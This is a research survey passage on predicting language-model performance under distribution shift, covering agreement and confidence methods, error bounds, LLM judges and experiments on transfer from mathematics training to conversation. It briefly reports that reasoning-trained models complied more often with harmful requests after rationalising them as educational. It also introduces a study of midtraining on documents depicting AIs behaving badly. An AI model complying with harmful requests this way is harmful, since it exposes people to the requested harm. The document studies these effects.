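The line can also slope downwards. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) describes networks trained on coloured digits, where the colour partly predicted the label and some training labels were wrong. When few labels were wrong, models that were better on the source were also better on the target, but when many were wrong, those models were worse on the target. In a similar experiment with satellite images, the upward slope returned when training stopped before the models had fitted the wrong labels. This problem is probably a greater danger with users' ratings than with competition answer keys, which contain few errors.

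Agreement also can't distinguish the stay world from the resign world, because the advisers' replies are the same in both. If the line's estimate of 90% accuracy is correct in one world, the true accuracy in the other is 10%.

### Models that share a starting point

Agreement can reveal errors only if the models make different ones. Developers now usually start with a foundation model, already trained on very broad data, and train it briefly for a particular task. Several copies trained this way may make the same errors. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) compares three ways of making the copies differ: starting the final layer from random values, shuffling the training data, and training each copy on a different tenth of the data.

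The table gives ALine-D's average error as a percentage of the true score. The image models classified corrupted photographs. The language models either found answers in passages from Amazon reviews or Reddit, after training on a different collection of passages, or judged whether one sentence follows from another.

| How the copies differ | Photographs | Amazon passages | Reddit passages | Sentence pairs |
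|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random final layer | 14.6% | 6.3% | 3.5% | 11.7% |
| Shuffled data | 37.0% | 10.3% | 9.6% | 15.4% |
| Different subsets | 35.9% | 16.2% | 13.9% | 15.5% |

With shuffled data or different subsets, the copies agreed almost as often on the target as on the source, so the agreement line predicted little loss of accuracy even though the models had become worse. Mixing language models from several families, including GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2, worked well, with errors between 1.6% and 6.3% on four collections of passages and 2.9% on the sentence pairs.

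The study's main results leave out collections where a line explains 95% or less of the variation in agreement. In one of these, made up of photographs blurred as if seen through frosted glass, the line explained 87% of the variation, but the estimates were off by 74%. Accuracy and agreement also correlated only weakly across snapshots of a language model that had no training for the task. A chat model answering a request about resigning is more like those snapshots than like a classifier trained to sort sentence pairs.

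### Confidence

A developer with only one model can use that model's confidence instead. The simplest method estimates accuracy as the average probability the model gives its chosen answers. This works only if the model is calibrated on the target, meaning that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Developers can calibrate a model on source questions, but *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) points out that networks calibrated on one domain are usually not calibrated on another.

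Their own method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), makes a weaker demand. It chooses a threshold $t$ so that the proportion of source questions with a confidence score $s(x)$ below $t$ equals the source error, then counts how many target questions fall below the same threshold:

$$\Pr_{S}[s(x)<t]=\varepsilon_S(h),\qquad \hat\varepsilon_T(h)=\Pr_{T}[s(x)<t].$$

Suppose a network missorts 10% of letters, and its confidence is below 0.7 for 10% of letters and 25% of emails. ATC then estimates that the network missorts 25% of emails. In tests on images and text, ATC's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. The method assumes that the share of examples below the threshold equals the error rate in both domains, which nobody can check without target grades. If a network was confidently wrong about emails, ATC would underestimate its error.

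Garg and colleagues also proved that no method of this kind works for every change of domain. Without restrictions on the classifier, its target accuracy can be worked out only if the source data, the target questions and the assumptions together determine the right answers on the target. An invented example shows how much the assumptions matter. Half of the existing users' messages are spam, and the word "offer" appears in 90% of the spam and 30% of the legitimate mail. A filter blocks every message containing the word, so it misclassifies 20% of their messages. In a new user's mailbox, 84% of messages contain the word.

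The same data give two different error rates for the filter on the new user's mail, depending on what is assumed to have stayed the same. If a message with the word is as likely to be spam as before (covariate shift), the error is 23%. If instead the word is as common within spam and within legitimate mail as before, 90% of the new user's mail must be spam, and the error is 12%.

### From an estimate to a bound

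Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, looked for a limit that would rarely be too optimistic. They defined the disagreement discrepancy between two classifiers as the increase in their disagreement from source to target:

$$\Delta(h,h')=\varepsilon_T(h,h')-\varepsilon_S(h,h').$$

Let $f$ be the function that gives the right answer to every question. A classifier's error is its disagreement with $f$, so

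$$\varepsilon_T(h)=\varepsilon_S(h)+\Delta(h,f).$$

This is exact, but no one can calculate the last term without target grades. Rosenfeld and Garg replace $f$ with a second classifier, the critic, which they train to agree with $h$ on source questions and disagree with it on target questions. They then assume that the critic $h'$ is at least as unfavourable to $h$ as the truth is:

$$\Delta(h,f)\le\Delta(h,h').$$

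Under this assumption, their Theorem 3.6 gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\varepsilon_T(h)\le\hat\varepsilon_S(h)+\hat\Delta(h,h')+\sqrt{\frac{(n_S+4n_T)\ln(1/\delta)}{2n_Sn_T}},$$

where the hats mark measurements on $n_S$ graded source questions and $n_T$ ungraded target questions that the critic did not train on. The proof applies Hoeffding's inequality to the error and the two disagreement rates together. Each source question can raise or lower the total by one unit, so its range is twice that of a target question, which explains the 4.

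Suppose a classifier has a source error of 5%, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of source questions and 20% of target questions. With 10,000 questions from each domain and 95% confidence, the bound on its target error is $0.05+0.18+0.027$, or about 26%.

This bound is usually much tighter than one based on the $\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H$-divergence, which allows for the worst pair of models in the class. Here one model in the pair is the classifier someone intends to use, and only an increase in disagreement counts. For the spam filter with a cut-off of 57, the critic that increases disagreement most has a cut-off of 5. The two filters disagree about 52% of the existing users' messages and 54.7% of the new user's, so the discrepancy is 0.027 and the bound is 5.7%, ignoring sampling error. The earlier bound was 10%, and the true error is 5.3%.

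The bound is only "almost" provable because it relies on an assumption about the critic. Apart from sampling error, that assumption is equivalent to the bound, so checking it requires the target grades that the method was supposed to replace. Rosenfeld and Garg defend the assumption by arguing that the critic, unlike the right answers, was chosen to make the classifier look bad. They add that if every reasonably simple rule that fits the source data implies a low target error, the error is more likely to be low than the true rule is to be very complicated. This reasoning is persuasive for image recognition, and their experiments support it.

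The tests covered 11 image collections and used critics that applied a linear function to either the classifier's internal features or its final scores for each answer. The last column below covers training methods that force the two domains to look alike inside the network, and the first two cover methods that do not, including ordinary training.

| Method | Average distance from the true error | True error within the prediction | The same, with domains made alike |
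|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.6 points | 12% of tests | 2% |
| ATC | 6.7 points | 30% | 18% |
| Critic using features | 28.1 points | 100% | 100% |
| Critic using final scores | 15.0 points | 99% | 75% |
| Critic using final scores, no sampling allowance | 8.3 points | 76% | 42% |

ATC gives the closest figures but underestimates the error in most tests, and Rosenfeld and Garg found that such underestimates grow as the true error rises. The critic is better for someone who needs to avoid underestimating the error. Rosenfeld and Garg predicted the weaker results in the last column, because training the network to hide the difference between domains also hides what a critic needs to disagree on only one domain.

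The critic's task is too easy for advice. If any internal feature of the "stay" or "resign" adviser separates mathematics from requests for advice, a linear critic can match the adviser on mathematics and, like the reckless adviser, answer every request for advice with the reply that the adviser gives less often. It then disagrees with the adviser on at least half of the requests, so the bound is never below 0.5. Restricting the critic to features that don't separate the domains would lower the bound, but there would then be little reason to believe that the critic disagrees with the adviser more than the correct replies do.

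### A flaw in the search for the critic

The bound also depends on finding a sufficiently hostile critic. Disagreement jumps whenever the critic changes an answer, and the usual training methods need a quantity that changes smoothly, so researchers minimise a smooth substitute. Let $s_c$ be the critic's score for answer $c$, and let $y$ be the classifier's answer. On target questions, Rosenfeld and Garg minimise

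$$\ln\Big(1+\exp\Big(s_y-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{c\neq y}s_c\Big)\Big),$$

where $K$ is the number of possible answers. On source questions they use the standard cross-entropy loss, which rewards agreement.

Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that this combination can fail whenever the number of possible answers, $K$, is more than two, even with unlimited data and an unlimitedly flexible critic. The failure occurs on questions that are somewhat more common in the target than in the source. The critic should disagree on all of them, but the substitute makes it agree when a question's source probability is more than $K/(2K-2)$ times its target probability.

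With ten possible answers, that fraction is 0.56. Suppose every target question is 0.6 times as common in the source as in the target, and the rest of the source questions never occur in the target. The best critic disagrees on every shared question and achieves a discrepancy of $1-0.6=0.4$. The critic that minimises the substitute agrees everywhere and achieves 0. For a classifier with a source error of 5%, the calculated bound is therefore 5% instead of 45%. This lower bound can be wrong, because the classifier's target error is 8.3% if all its errors fall on shared questions.

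Marchant and colleagues replace the loss on target questions with $-\ln(1-\sigma(s)_y)$, where $\sigma(s)_y$ is the probability that the critic gives to the classifier's answer. They present a proof that minimising the new combination also maximises the true discrepancy. The result seems to need a further condition when there are more than two answers. In the example above, a critic minimises the new loss by giving the classifier's answer a probability of 0.375, no matter how it divides the rest among the other nine answers. If it divides the rest evenly, each gets 0.069, and the critic still agrees with the classifier.

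The experiments are a better reason to prefer the new loss. Marchant and colleagues repeated Rosenfeld and Garg's tests on 130 combinations of model and domain change, and the new loss gave the larger discrepancy in almost 80% of them. They also altered target images to make the bound fail. When they altered half of the images, the new loss beat both older ones every time. The resulting bounds were more reliable, but for small values of $\delta$ they still failed more often than the theorem allows.

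### Agreement and confidence in written advice

All these methods need a way to tell whether two answers match. The 2024 study of foundation models also tested models that write short answers, and measured agreement by the word overlap between the answers. Estimates from copies of GPT-2 with random starting values were off by 5% to 14%. Word overlap is reasonable for a name or a date, but "You should resign this month" and "You should not resign this month" score 0.91 out of 1. Two sensible replies in different words could score close to 0. The study leaves longer texts to future work.

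A developer could reduce each reply to its main recommendation and compare those. That restores a fixed list of answers, but it ignores whether the reply mentioned the notice period or asked about the savings. Confidence is also hard to interpret, because a model may divide its probability among a hundred wordings of the same advice. A low probability for any one wording is therefore weak evidence of whether the advice is good.

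Recent work on evaluation with few or no labels mostly still assumes that models choose their answers from a fixed list. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) combines a small number of labelled examples with many unlabelled ones to estimate the accuracy of several classifiers. Its estimates were 2.3 times as accurate as those from the labelled examples alone when the classifiers were built from language models and sorted news articles and sentence pairs. The method could help a company check how accurately its model sorts requests by topic, but it doesn't evaluate the model's replies to them.

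Researchers usually ask other language models to judge free text. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) tested such judges on answers to exam questions that people had also graded. Judges that could see the reference answer agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another, but judges without it agreed with them poorly. Newer judges may do better, but they would always have to judge advice without a reference answer.

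Using several judges does not remove a bias that they share. Judges that all favour warm replies, for example, will agree about a warm reply even when its advice is bad. *Who can we trust?* (2026), which combines comparisons from a jury of language models, warns that better agreement among judges doesn't mean that their common biases have gone. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026), judges agreed less about models with higher quality scores, with a correlation of −0.51 across 32 models. Those scores also come from automated judging, so they are weak evidence about quality itself, but the correlation does show that a developer can't use agreement as a substitute for quality.

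### Predicting conversation scores from benchmark scores

Another approach treats each model as one data point. If people have already graded conversations with many models, a developer can look for a relation between those grades and the models' scores on checkable benchmarks, then use it to predict the grades a new model would get. In *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025) mention career advice as an example of a task for which they would like to predict grades this way.

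One study compared four Llama 2 chat models, ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters, on 160 benchmarks. At least three people rated each of 11,291 single exchanges and 2,081 longer conversations, comparing the Llama reply with one from GPT-3.5. Most benchmarks correlated strongly with most kinds of human rating, but the ratings for safety, and for conversations that tried to draw out dishonest or harmful replies, tended to fall as benchmark scores rose. A regression fitted to three of the models predicted the fourth's ratings fairly well.

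With only four models, the correlation between two unrelated, normally distributed quantities will exceed 0.8 one time in ten. The regression had about 150 benchmark scores to choose from and only three models to fit, so countless different sets of weights would have fitted perfectly. Schaeffer and colleagues themselves warn against reading too much into the result. The models also differed mainly in size, and anything that improves with size will correlate with anything else that does. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) measured this effect in a reasoning benchmark, where the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after allowing for model size.

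Later studies are larger or have stricter controls. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) tested whether scores on common-sense benchmarks help predict how well models from unseen families handle language in context, beyond what size and general ability predict. The scores helped only unevenly. *Putting HUMANS first* (2026) proposes a regression that predicts users' satisfaction with audio models from the models' scores on individual benchmark items.

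The largest test of prediction between benchmarks comes from Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*. They collected 2,604 published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which fill 23% of the possible combinations. Two numbers per model and two per benchmark were enough to predict most of the scores. Roughly, their method fits

$$\ln\frac{s_{mb}}{1-s_{mb}}\approx u_{m1}v_{b1}+u_{m2}v_{b2},$$

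where $s_{mb}$ is the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$, as a fraction. For scores that they had hidden, the median error was 4.6 points. With five well-chosen benchmarks as the known scores, it was 3.9. They also predicted 27 models using only data from before each model's release, and the median error was 4.8 points with five known scores.

These are good predictions for a developer deciding which tests to run, but weaker evidence about advice, because the scores mainly concern mathematics, code, knowledge and work with software tools. A median also doesn't limit how large the errors above it can be. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) gives a reason to expect more trouble with open-ended tasks. When a question has several legitimate answers and the examiner compares each reply with only one of them, model scores vary between test runs even if nothing else changes.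 Averaging these scores with stable mathematics scores can hide this variation.

*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) provides the closest evidence on ordinary requests. It uses conversations from Arena, a website where users compare replies from two anonymous models. A language model judged the factual accuracy of each reply. Across 106 models, average judged accuracy correlated at 0.66 with an index of seven benchmarks, mostly in mathematics, science and code, so the index accounts for about 44% of the variation between models. But only 9% of the total variation in judged accuracy is between models, and the rest is between replies from the same model. The index therefore probably explains only roughly 4% of the variation in judged accuracy across individual replies.

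Users also want more than accuracy. Fradkin and colleagues used the votes to estimate individual users' tastes, then simulated a service that picked the reply each user would like best from ten models. They estimate that users would prefer this reply to the best single model's reply 65% of the time. The models the service picked had an average benchmark index of 63, compared with 70 for that single model. Anyone who predicts a model's conversation score therefore has to decide whose tastes the score represents.

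A developer could still add graded advice to Zeng and Papailiopoulos's collection as a benchmark. Their rules require scores from at least eight models, so people would have to grade advice from eight earlier models before the method could predict a new model's score without more grading. But the prediction could fail for a model trained in a new way. Yin and colleagues' two models had similar mathematics scores but differed so much in conversation that any rule using only the mathematics score would have been wrong by about 15 points or more for at least one.

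## Training experiments that measure transfer from checkable tasks to conversation

Yin and colleagues ran the experiment that bears most directly on the step from checkable tasks to advice, and it produced the two models with similar mathematics scores and very different conversation scores. They varied the training questions and the reward separately. Earlier comparisons usually set a model trained on mathematics with a checker against a model trained on chat with a reward model, so nobody could tell whether the questions or the reward made the difference.

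### Separating the questions from the reward

Each run started from Qwen3-4B-Base, an open four-billion-parameter model that had not been trained as a chatbot, and used 5,000 prompts from one of three pools or a mixture of them. The mathematics pool contains competition problems. The web pool contains questions from many subjects, mostly science and engineering, with reference answers. The chat pool contains ordinary requests, such as help with a school science project or affordable places to stay in Hong Kong, and only 4.4% of it is mathematics or statistics.

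A program checked the final answers to the competition problems, and a small model compared answers to the web questions with reference answers. The eight-billion-parameter reward model scored whole replies without a reference answer. It can score a reply to any prompt, so Yin and colleagues could also use it on the mathematics and web pools, changing the reward while keeping the same questions.

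Every run used the proximal policy optimization (PPO) algorithm without a KL penalty. PPO makes the words of a reply more probable if the reply scored better than a second network had predicted, and it limits how far each update can move the model. Each run made 15 passes over its prompts, which took about three hours on eight GPUs.

Two tests measured conversational ability. AlpacaEval 2 compares the model's replies to 805 requests with replies from GPT-4 Turbo, and adjusts the win rate for length. Arena-Hard compares its replies to 500 requests with those from an early version of GPT-4, and doesn't adjust for length. In both, a larger model, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, picked the better reply. MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, measured mathematical ability.

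| Training prompts | Reward | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | None | 71.6% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics | Checker | 79.8% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Web | Checker | 77.6% | 35.1% | 65.9% |
| Web | Reward model | 78.6% | 47.8% | 73.7% |
| Half mathematics, half chat | Reward model | 78.6% | 54.0% | 76.6% |
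| Chat | Reward model | 79.2% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Mathematics training with a checker improved conversation. It raised AlpacaEval 2 scores by 25.6 points, 45% of the 56.9-point gain from chat training. On Arena-Hard, it produced 71% of the gain from chat training. Chat training also improved mathematics, producing 93% of the gain from mathematics training on MATH500 and 61% on the harder AIME competition problems.

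The table also shows that the mathematics runs gained more on AlpacaEval 2 from a change of prompts than from a change of reward. Replacing the checker with the reward model on the same competition problems added 4.4 points, while keeping the reward model and replacing the problems with chat prompts added 26.9. On the web prompts, replacing the checker with the reward model added 12.7 points. Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward mattered more there because replies to those questions can differ in more than the final answer. The experiment could not pair the checker with the chat prompts, because no checker can score replies to them.

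Response length doesn't explain the differences. With Arena-Hard's optional correction for length and formatting, the chat-trained model still leads the mathematics-trained one by 77.0% to 62.8%.

Adding more checkable questions did not close the gap either. General-Reasoner-4B, which other researchers had trained on about 230,000 web prompts, reached 30.3% on AlpacaEval 2, while a run that used the reward model on only 1,000 chat prompts reached 34.8%. Pfau guessed in a forum comment that training on a checkable task, such as solving olympiad problems, takes perhaps three to ten times as many samples as training directly on a neighbouring task that is hard to check, such as judging which of two proofs is clearer. For conversation the ratio seems to be far higher, and extra samples may never be enough if training with a checker levels off too low. The mathematics run scored 27.2%, 29.7% and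 29.9% after 5, 10 and 15 passes, while the chat run scored 42.4%, 45.1% and 61.2%.

### Learning to chat or learning to finish

Some of the gain from mathematics training probably has little to do with reasoning. A base model often fails to end its replies. On Arena-Hard, 25.6% of replies reached the length limit before mathematics training, compared with 3.2% after. Any training that rewards a complete answer might fix this.

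A model that can already hold a conversation provides one check. Yin and colleagues repeated four of their runs on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions. Mathematics training raised its AlpacaEval 2 score from 20.8% to 23.3%, and chat training raised it to 35.1%. The gain from mathematics training was therefore 17% of the gain from chat training, and on Arena-Hard it was 6%. For Qwen3-8B-Base, which like the four-billion-parameter model had no chat training, the shares were 43% and 59%, respectively.

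The Llama model also differs from the others in family and size, and it gained less on mathematics, so the comparison is only suggestive. But a developer who adds RLVR to an existing chatbot should probably expect a result closer to Llama's than to the 45%.

### How large the extra term in a bound would have to be

A distance-based bound adds a term to the source error to cover everything that might go wrong on the target. The results show how large that term would have to be for these models. Take one minus the win rate as the loss on conversation. The mathematics-trained model has a source error of 0.202 and a loss of 0.701 on AlpacaEval 2, so no valid bound can have an extra term below

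$$0.701-0.202\approx0.50.$$

A term of only 0.18 would be enough for the chat-trained model, but the classical bound uses the same term for every model in the class. If the class includes the base model, which has a source error of 0.284 and a loss of 0.957, the term must be at least 0.67. The bound for the chat-trained model is then at least 0.88, although that model's actual loss is 0.39. So even a perfectly calculated term would give a poor guarantee for the best model in the experiment, unless there were a theoretical reason to exclude the base model.

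A win rate is an awkward basis for a loss because it depends on the opponent. A sensible reply counts as a failure if GPT-4 Turbo's is slightly better, and a model exactly as good as GPT-4 Turbo would have a loss of 0.5. The published win rate is also adjusted for length, so it is not the simple average over requests that Hoeffding's inequality requires. Without the adjustment, the mathematics-trained model's win rate is 30.8%, and the extra term is 0.49 instead of 0.50.

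The choice of judge matters far more. Yin and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash judge three of the models again, using the same requests and opponents.

| Test | Judge | Mathematics-trained | Chat-trained | Extra term for the mathematics-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | Qwen2 | 29.9% | 61.2% | 0.50 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | Gemini | 8.9% | 21.9% | 0.71 |
| Arena-Hard | Qwen2 | 64.2% | 79.4% | 0.16 |
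| Arena-Hard | Gemini | 32.8% | 40.5% | 0.47 |

Gemini ranks the two models in the same order as Qwen2, and Yin and colleagues reasonably conclude that the advantage of chat training doesn't depend on the judge. The ranking is enough for choosing between the models, but a bound concerns the size of the loss under one fixed scoring rule. A bound of 0.75 on the mathematics-trained model's loss could hold under Qwen2's scores but would be false under Gemini's, which give a loss of 0.91. Carrying the bound from one judge to the other would require adding the average difference between their scores, which is at least 0.21 for this model and at least 0.39 for the chat-trained one.

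Even the 45% depends on the judge. Gemini did not score the base model, so the exact share under Gemini is unknown, but it is at most 41%. That is the share if the base model would have scored zero (8.9 divided by 21.9), and any higher score would make the share smaller.

Two further runs show that a model can improve on the source while getting worse on the target. Yin and colleagues gave the chat-trained model a second stage of training on mathematics with the checker. Its MATH500 score rose from 79.2% to 80.4%, while its AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 61.2% to 52.2% and its Arena-Hard score barely changed. When they trained on mathematics first and chat second, the model reached 83.2% on MATH500 and 80.3% on Arena-Hard, but only 48.8% on AlpacaEval 2.

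In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) conclude that reasoning learned from checkable tasks doesn't carry over well to essay outlines or meal plans. Four published models trained mainly on mathematics averaged between 8.2 and 37.4 on three chat tests and a test of creative writing. Four models that Bhaskar and colleagues trained on real users' requests, with a reward model and reasoning before each reply, averaged between 42.4 and 54.1.

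Their figures are nevertheless close to those of Yin and colleagues. On AlpacaEval 2, the base Qwen2.5-7B scored 4.5%, a version trained on mathematics with a checker scored 35.4%, and a version trained on users' requests scored 54.0%. The mathematics-trained version therefore gained 62% as much as the version trained on users' requests. The recipes differ in too many ways for the exact share to mean much, but both groups find that training on mathematics helps a base model a good deal, though much less than chat training does.

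### The Transferability Index

Most other studies of transfer use only targets that a program can check. The best known, *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025), evaluated more than 20 published models on twelve tests, divided equally into three groups. The first group is mathematics. The second covers reasoning in other fields, including code, planning, graduate-level science and medical exams. The third, labelled non-reasoning, covers answering questions about a passage, following instructions, spotting invented facts and common sense about time.

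To compare models, they divide the change in each test score by the base model's score and average the results over the group. For a group of $n$ tests, this average relative gain is

$$G=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\frac{s_i}{s_i^{0}}-1\Big),$$

where $s_i$ is the trained model's score on test $i$ and $s_i^{0}$ is the base model's. The Transferability Index compares the gain in another group with the gain in mathematics:

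$$\mathrm{TI}=100\times\frac{G_{\text{target}}}{G_{\text{mathematics}}}.$$

If mathematics scores rise by 50% on average and the other scores by 10%, the index is 20. A negative index means the other scores fell.

The training method mattered more than the model's size or family. Nine of the listed models were trained with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to reproduce written solutions. All nine had a negative index on the non-reasoning tests, from −3.1 to −166.3. Five of the six models trained with reinforcement learning had a positive index. The exception, DAPO-Qwen-32B, had an index of −6.8, so reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee even a positive index.

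Published models differ in many ways, so Huan and colleagues also trained two of their own from Qwen3-14B-Base, using the same 47,000 mathematics problems for both. They trained one to reproduce a stronger model's correct solutions and the other by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct answers.

| Model | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Non-reasoning | Index for non-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
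| Base model | 27.7% | 30.2% | 45.7% | |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 49.8% | 45.3% | 21.1% | −41.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8% | 51.0% | 53.2% | +29.3 |

The index exaggerates this striking contrast. The reinforcement-learning model's score on questions about a passage rose from 10.0% to 28.2%, a relative gain of 182%. The other three non-reasoning scores rose by 1% to 14%. Without the questions about a passage, the index falls from 29.3 to about 5.

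Some of the losses may also have little to do with forgotten ability. After supervised fine-tuning, the model scored 2.3% at telling invented facts from true ones, far below what guessing between two answers would score. The scoring program probably often failed to extract an answer from the model's output.

Another problem is that the index divides by the gain in mathematics, so a small gain there makes the index very large. A version trained on solutions without long reasoning had an index of +741.5 on other reasoning tests, compared with +79.6 for the reinforcement-learning model, although their relative gains on those tests were similar. By the same formula, with MATH500 as the source, the mathematics-trained model of Yin and colleagues has an index of about 5,200 on AlpacaEval 2, but it still lost 70% of its comparisons. The index can show whether a score went up or down, but not how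 good the model is on the target.

Huan and colleagues also measured how much training changed each model's word choices. One of their test requests asks for an email telling a boss that the user is quitting, with a title in double angle brackets. The test checks for the brackets, and whether the user should quit doesn't affect the score. They compared the tokens in each trained model's reply with the base model's ranking of the same tokens. The ranks differed for 14 tokens with reinforcement learning and 158 with supervised fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model's reply was full of words like "wait" and "alternatively".

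Small movements of this kind could in principle support a guarantee. For any score between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality limits the change in a model's error to

$$|\text{err}(\pi)-\text{err}(\pi_{\text{ref}})|\le\sqrt{K/2},$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence between the trained model's replies and the base model's. Nobody needs grades to estimate $K$. A developer who had already graded the base model's advice could then limit the harm done by later training on mathematics. On the instruction-following test, Huan and colleagues measured a divergence of 0.019 for the reinforcement-learning model. If that is an average per token, a reply of 150 tokens gives $K\approx2.9$ and a limit of 1.2, which is vacuous. A limit of 0.1 would need $K=0.02$ for the whole reply.

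### How long and on what the model trains

Later studies dispute the claim that supervised fine-tuning transfers poorly. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same weak transfer after one pass over about 20,000 mathematics solutions, then kept training. Scores on code, science, instruction following and conversation mostly fell at first, then recovered, and after eight passes many were above the base model's. Whether training on mathematics raises or lowers scores in other domains can therefore depend on how long the training continues.

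The conversation results are the most useful here, because the mathematics and conversation scores diverged. The researchers trained models on the same solutions with and without the long reasoning that preceded the final write-up. A reward model scored the replies to AlpacaEval requests on a scale with no natural zero.

| Base model | Training solutions | MATH500 | AlpacaEval reward score |
|---|---|---|---|
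| Qwen3-14B | With long reasoning | 95.1% | 1.42 |
| Qwen3-14B | Without | 82.4% | 2.11 |
| Qwen3-8B | With long reasoning | 90.1% | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-8B | Without | 77.4% | 1.85 |
| InternLM2.5-20B | With long reasoning | 80.3% | 0.93 |
| InternLM2.5-20B | Without | 57.9% | 1.23 |

For all three base models, the kind of training that produced the higher mathematics score produced the lower conversation score. Both kinds raised the conversation score above the base model's, so transfer was always positive, but the mathematics score was a poor guide to its size.

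Training on long reasoning also made the models less safe. They complied with harmful requests more often, after concluding in their reasoning that the requests had an acceptable purpose, such as education. Safety declined much less without the long reasoning.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, argue that earlier comparisons gave reinforcement learning more data. Reinforcement learning typically uses eight attempts at each problem, while supervised fine-tuning uses one correct solution. Supervised fine-tuning did equally well on twelve tests of general reasoning when they trained on as many attempts as reinforcement learning had used, about 138,000 including wrong ones. It did better when a tenth of the attempts came from a stronger model. They attribute this to rare solution methods, which appear often enough to learn from only in a large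 set of attempts.

None of the twelve tests is a conversation. On one of them, MMLU-Pro, whose questions mostly have ten options, the base model scored 9.2%, the reinforcement-learning model 45.7%, and one of the fine-tuned models 1.1%. Guessing would give about 10%, so the 1.1% must mostly reflect answers in a form that the scoring program couldn't read. Part of the rise to 45.7% may likewise reflect answers in a form that it could read. Format can therefore account for part of the measured transfer even when the target task has an answer key.

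### When training on one domain harms another

In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared 18 published models with their versions before reinforcement learning. Average accuracy rose 2.87 points in the domains the models had trained on and fell 3.19 points elsewhere. Twelve of the 18 models got worse outside their training domains, but eight also got worse inside them. The average gain in the training domains comes entirely from two models, which gained 25 and 30 points.

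Their own training runs are better evidence. They trained three versions of a model with 1.5 billion parameters, each on 40,000 problems in mathematics, code, or subjects that depend on knowledge. The mathematics version improved at mathematics and code but got worse at questions about law, medicine and finance. These subjects are close to what people ask advice about, although every test question has a reference answer. Over the whole run, accuracy rose by 3.1 points on mathematics and fell by 1.8 points on everything else. The same training on a Llama model with three billion parameters raised accuracy elsewhere by 1.4 points, so whether other subjects improve or get worse can depend on the starting model.

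Studies of the same pair of domains also disagree about whether training on one helps or hurts the other. Yin and colleagues found that mathematics training raised the score on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, by 24.4 points, and Hu and colleagues also found that mathematics helps with code. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that mathematics training helps with puzzles but often makes models worse at coding. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), a model reached about 97% on a logic test only when it trained on logic problems, while training on mathematics or science left it near 30%. When a model trained on two domains in turn, the order affected the results.

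A model can even improve in a target domain without learning much in the source domain. *REASONING GYM* (2025) describes a model that trained on games and remained poor at them, but improved by 21.8% on algebra. This result counts against any theory that predicts target performance from source performance alone. If results vary this much between domains that all have answer keys, the gain from mathematics to conversation in one family of models is weak evidence that another family will show the same gain.

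### Predicting transfer before training

In *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast which domains supervised fine-tuning would affect. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a language model's internal activity as thousands of features, with only a few active at a time. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one concept.

The forecast has two steps. First, they put a few worked mathematics solutions in the model's prompt and record which 100 features change most. This imitates training, and 57 of the 100 features were also among the 100 that changed most after real training. Then they measure how strongly questions from another domain activate those features. In the simpler version, the score for a target domain $T$ is

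$$\mathrm{STS}(T)=\mathbb E_{x\sim T}\sum_{j\in D}h_j(x),$$

where $D$ is the set of 100 features and $h_j(x)$ is the activity of feature $j$ on question $x$. The score resembles a distance between domains that counts only the differences training is likely to affect, and it needs no target grades.

A second version, which also uses five solved examples from the target domain, had a correlation above 0.75 with the size of the actual change in three models. Zhang and colleagues calculated the correlations on subjects chosen because their scores had changed the most or the least, which tends to make a correlation look stronger.

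The score predicts how much a domain will change, but not whether it will improve. In these experiments, the models got worse at nearly every subject after training on 817 mathematics solutions. Engineering fell by 9 to 12 points, and mathematics itself fell slightly in two of the three models.

The method worked poorly for reinforcement learning. The features that changed in the prompt overlapped much less with those that changed in training, and the correlation was low. The correlation became strong when Zhang and colleagues used the features that had changed in training, but finding those requires a finished training run.

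A developer could apply the simpler version to requests for advice, since it needs only the requests. A high score would be a good reason to grade some of the model's advice after training. A low score would be only weakly reassuring, because a few features that barely matter for exam questions might matter a great deal for a reply about resigning.

### From training documents to behaviour

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tests a different kind of transfer in a larger model, starting from documents about how AI systems behave. Midtraining is a stage between the initial training on general text and the later training on tasks. The researchers made three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025. One was trained on 230,000 documents in which AIs choose well, another on 230,000 in which they choose badly, and the third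 skipped midtraining. All three then had the same training on mathematics, code and questions with checkable answers, without any safety training.

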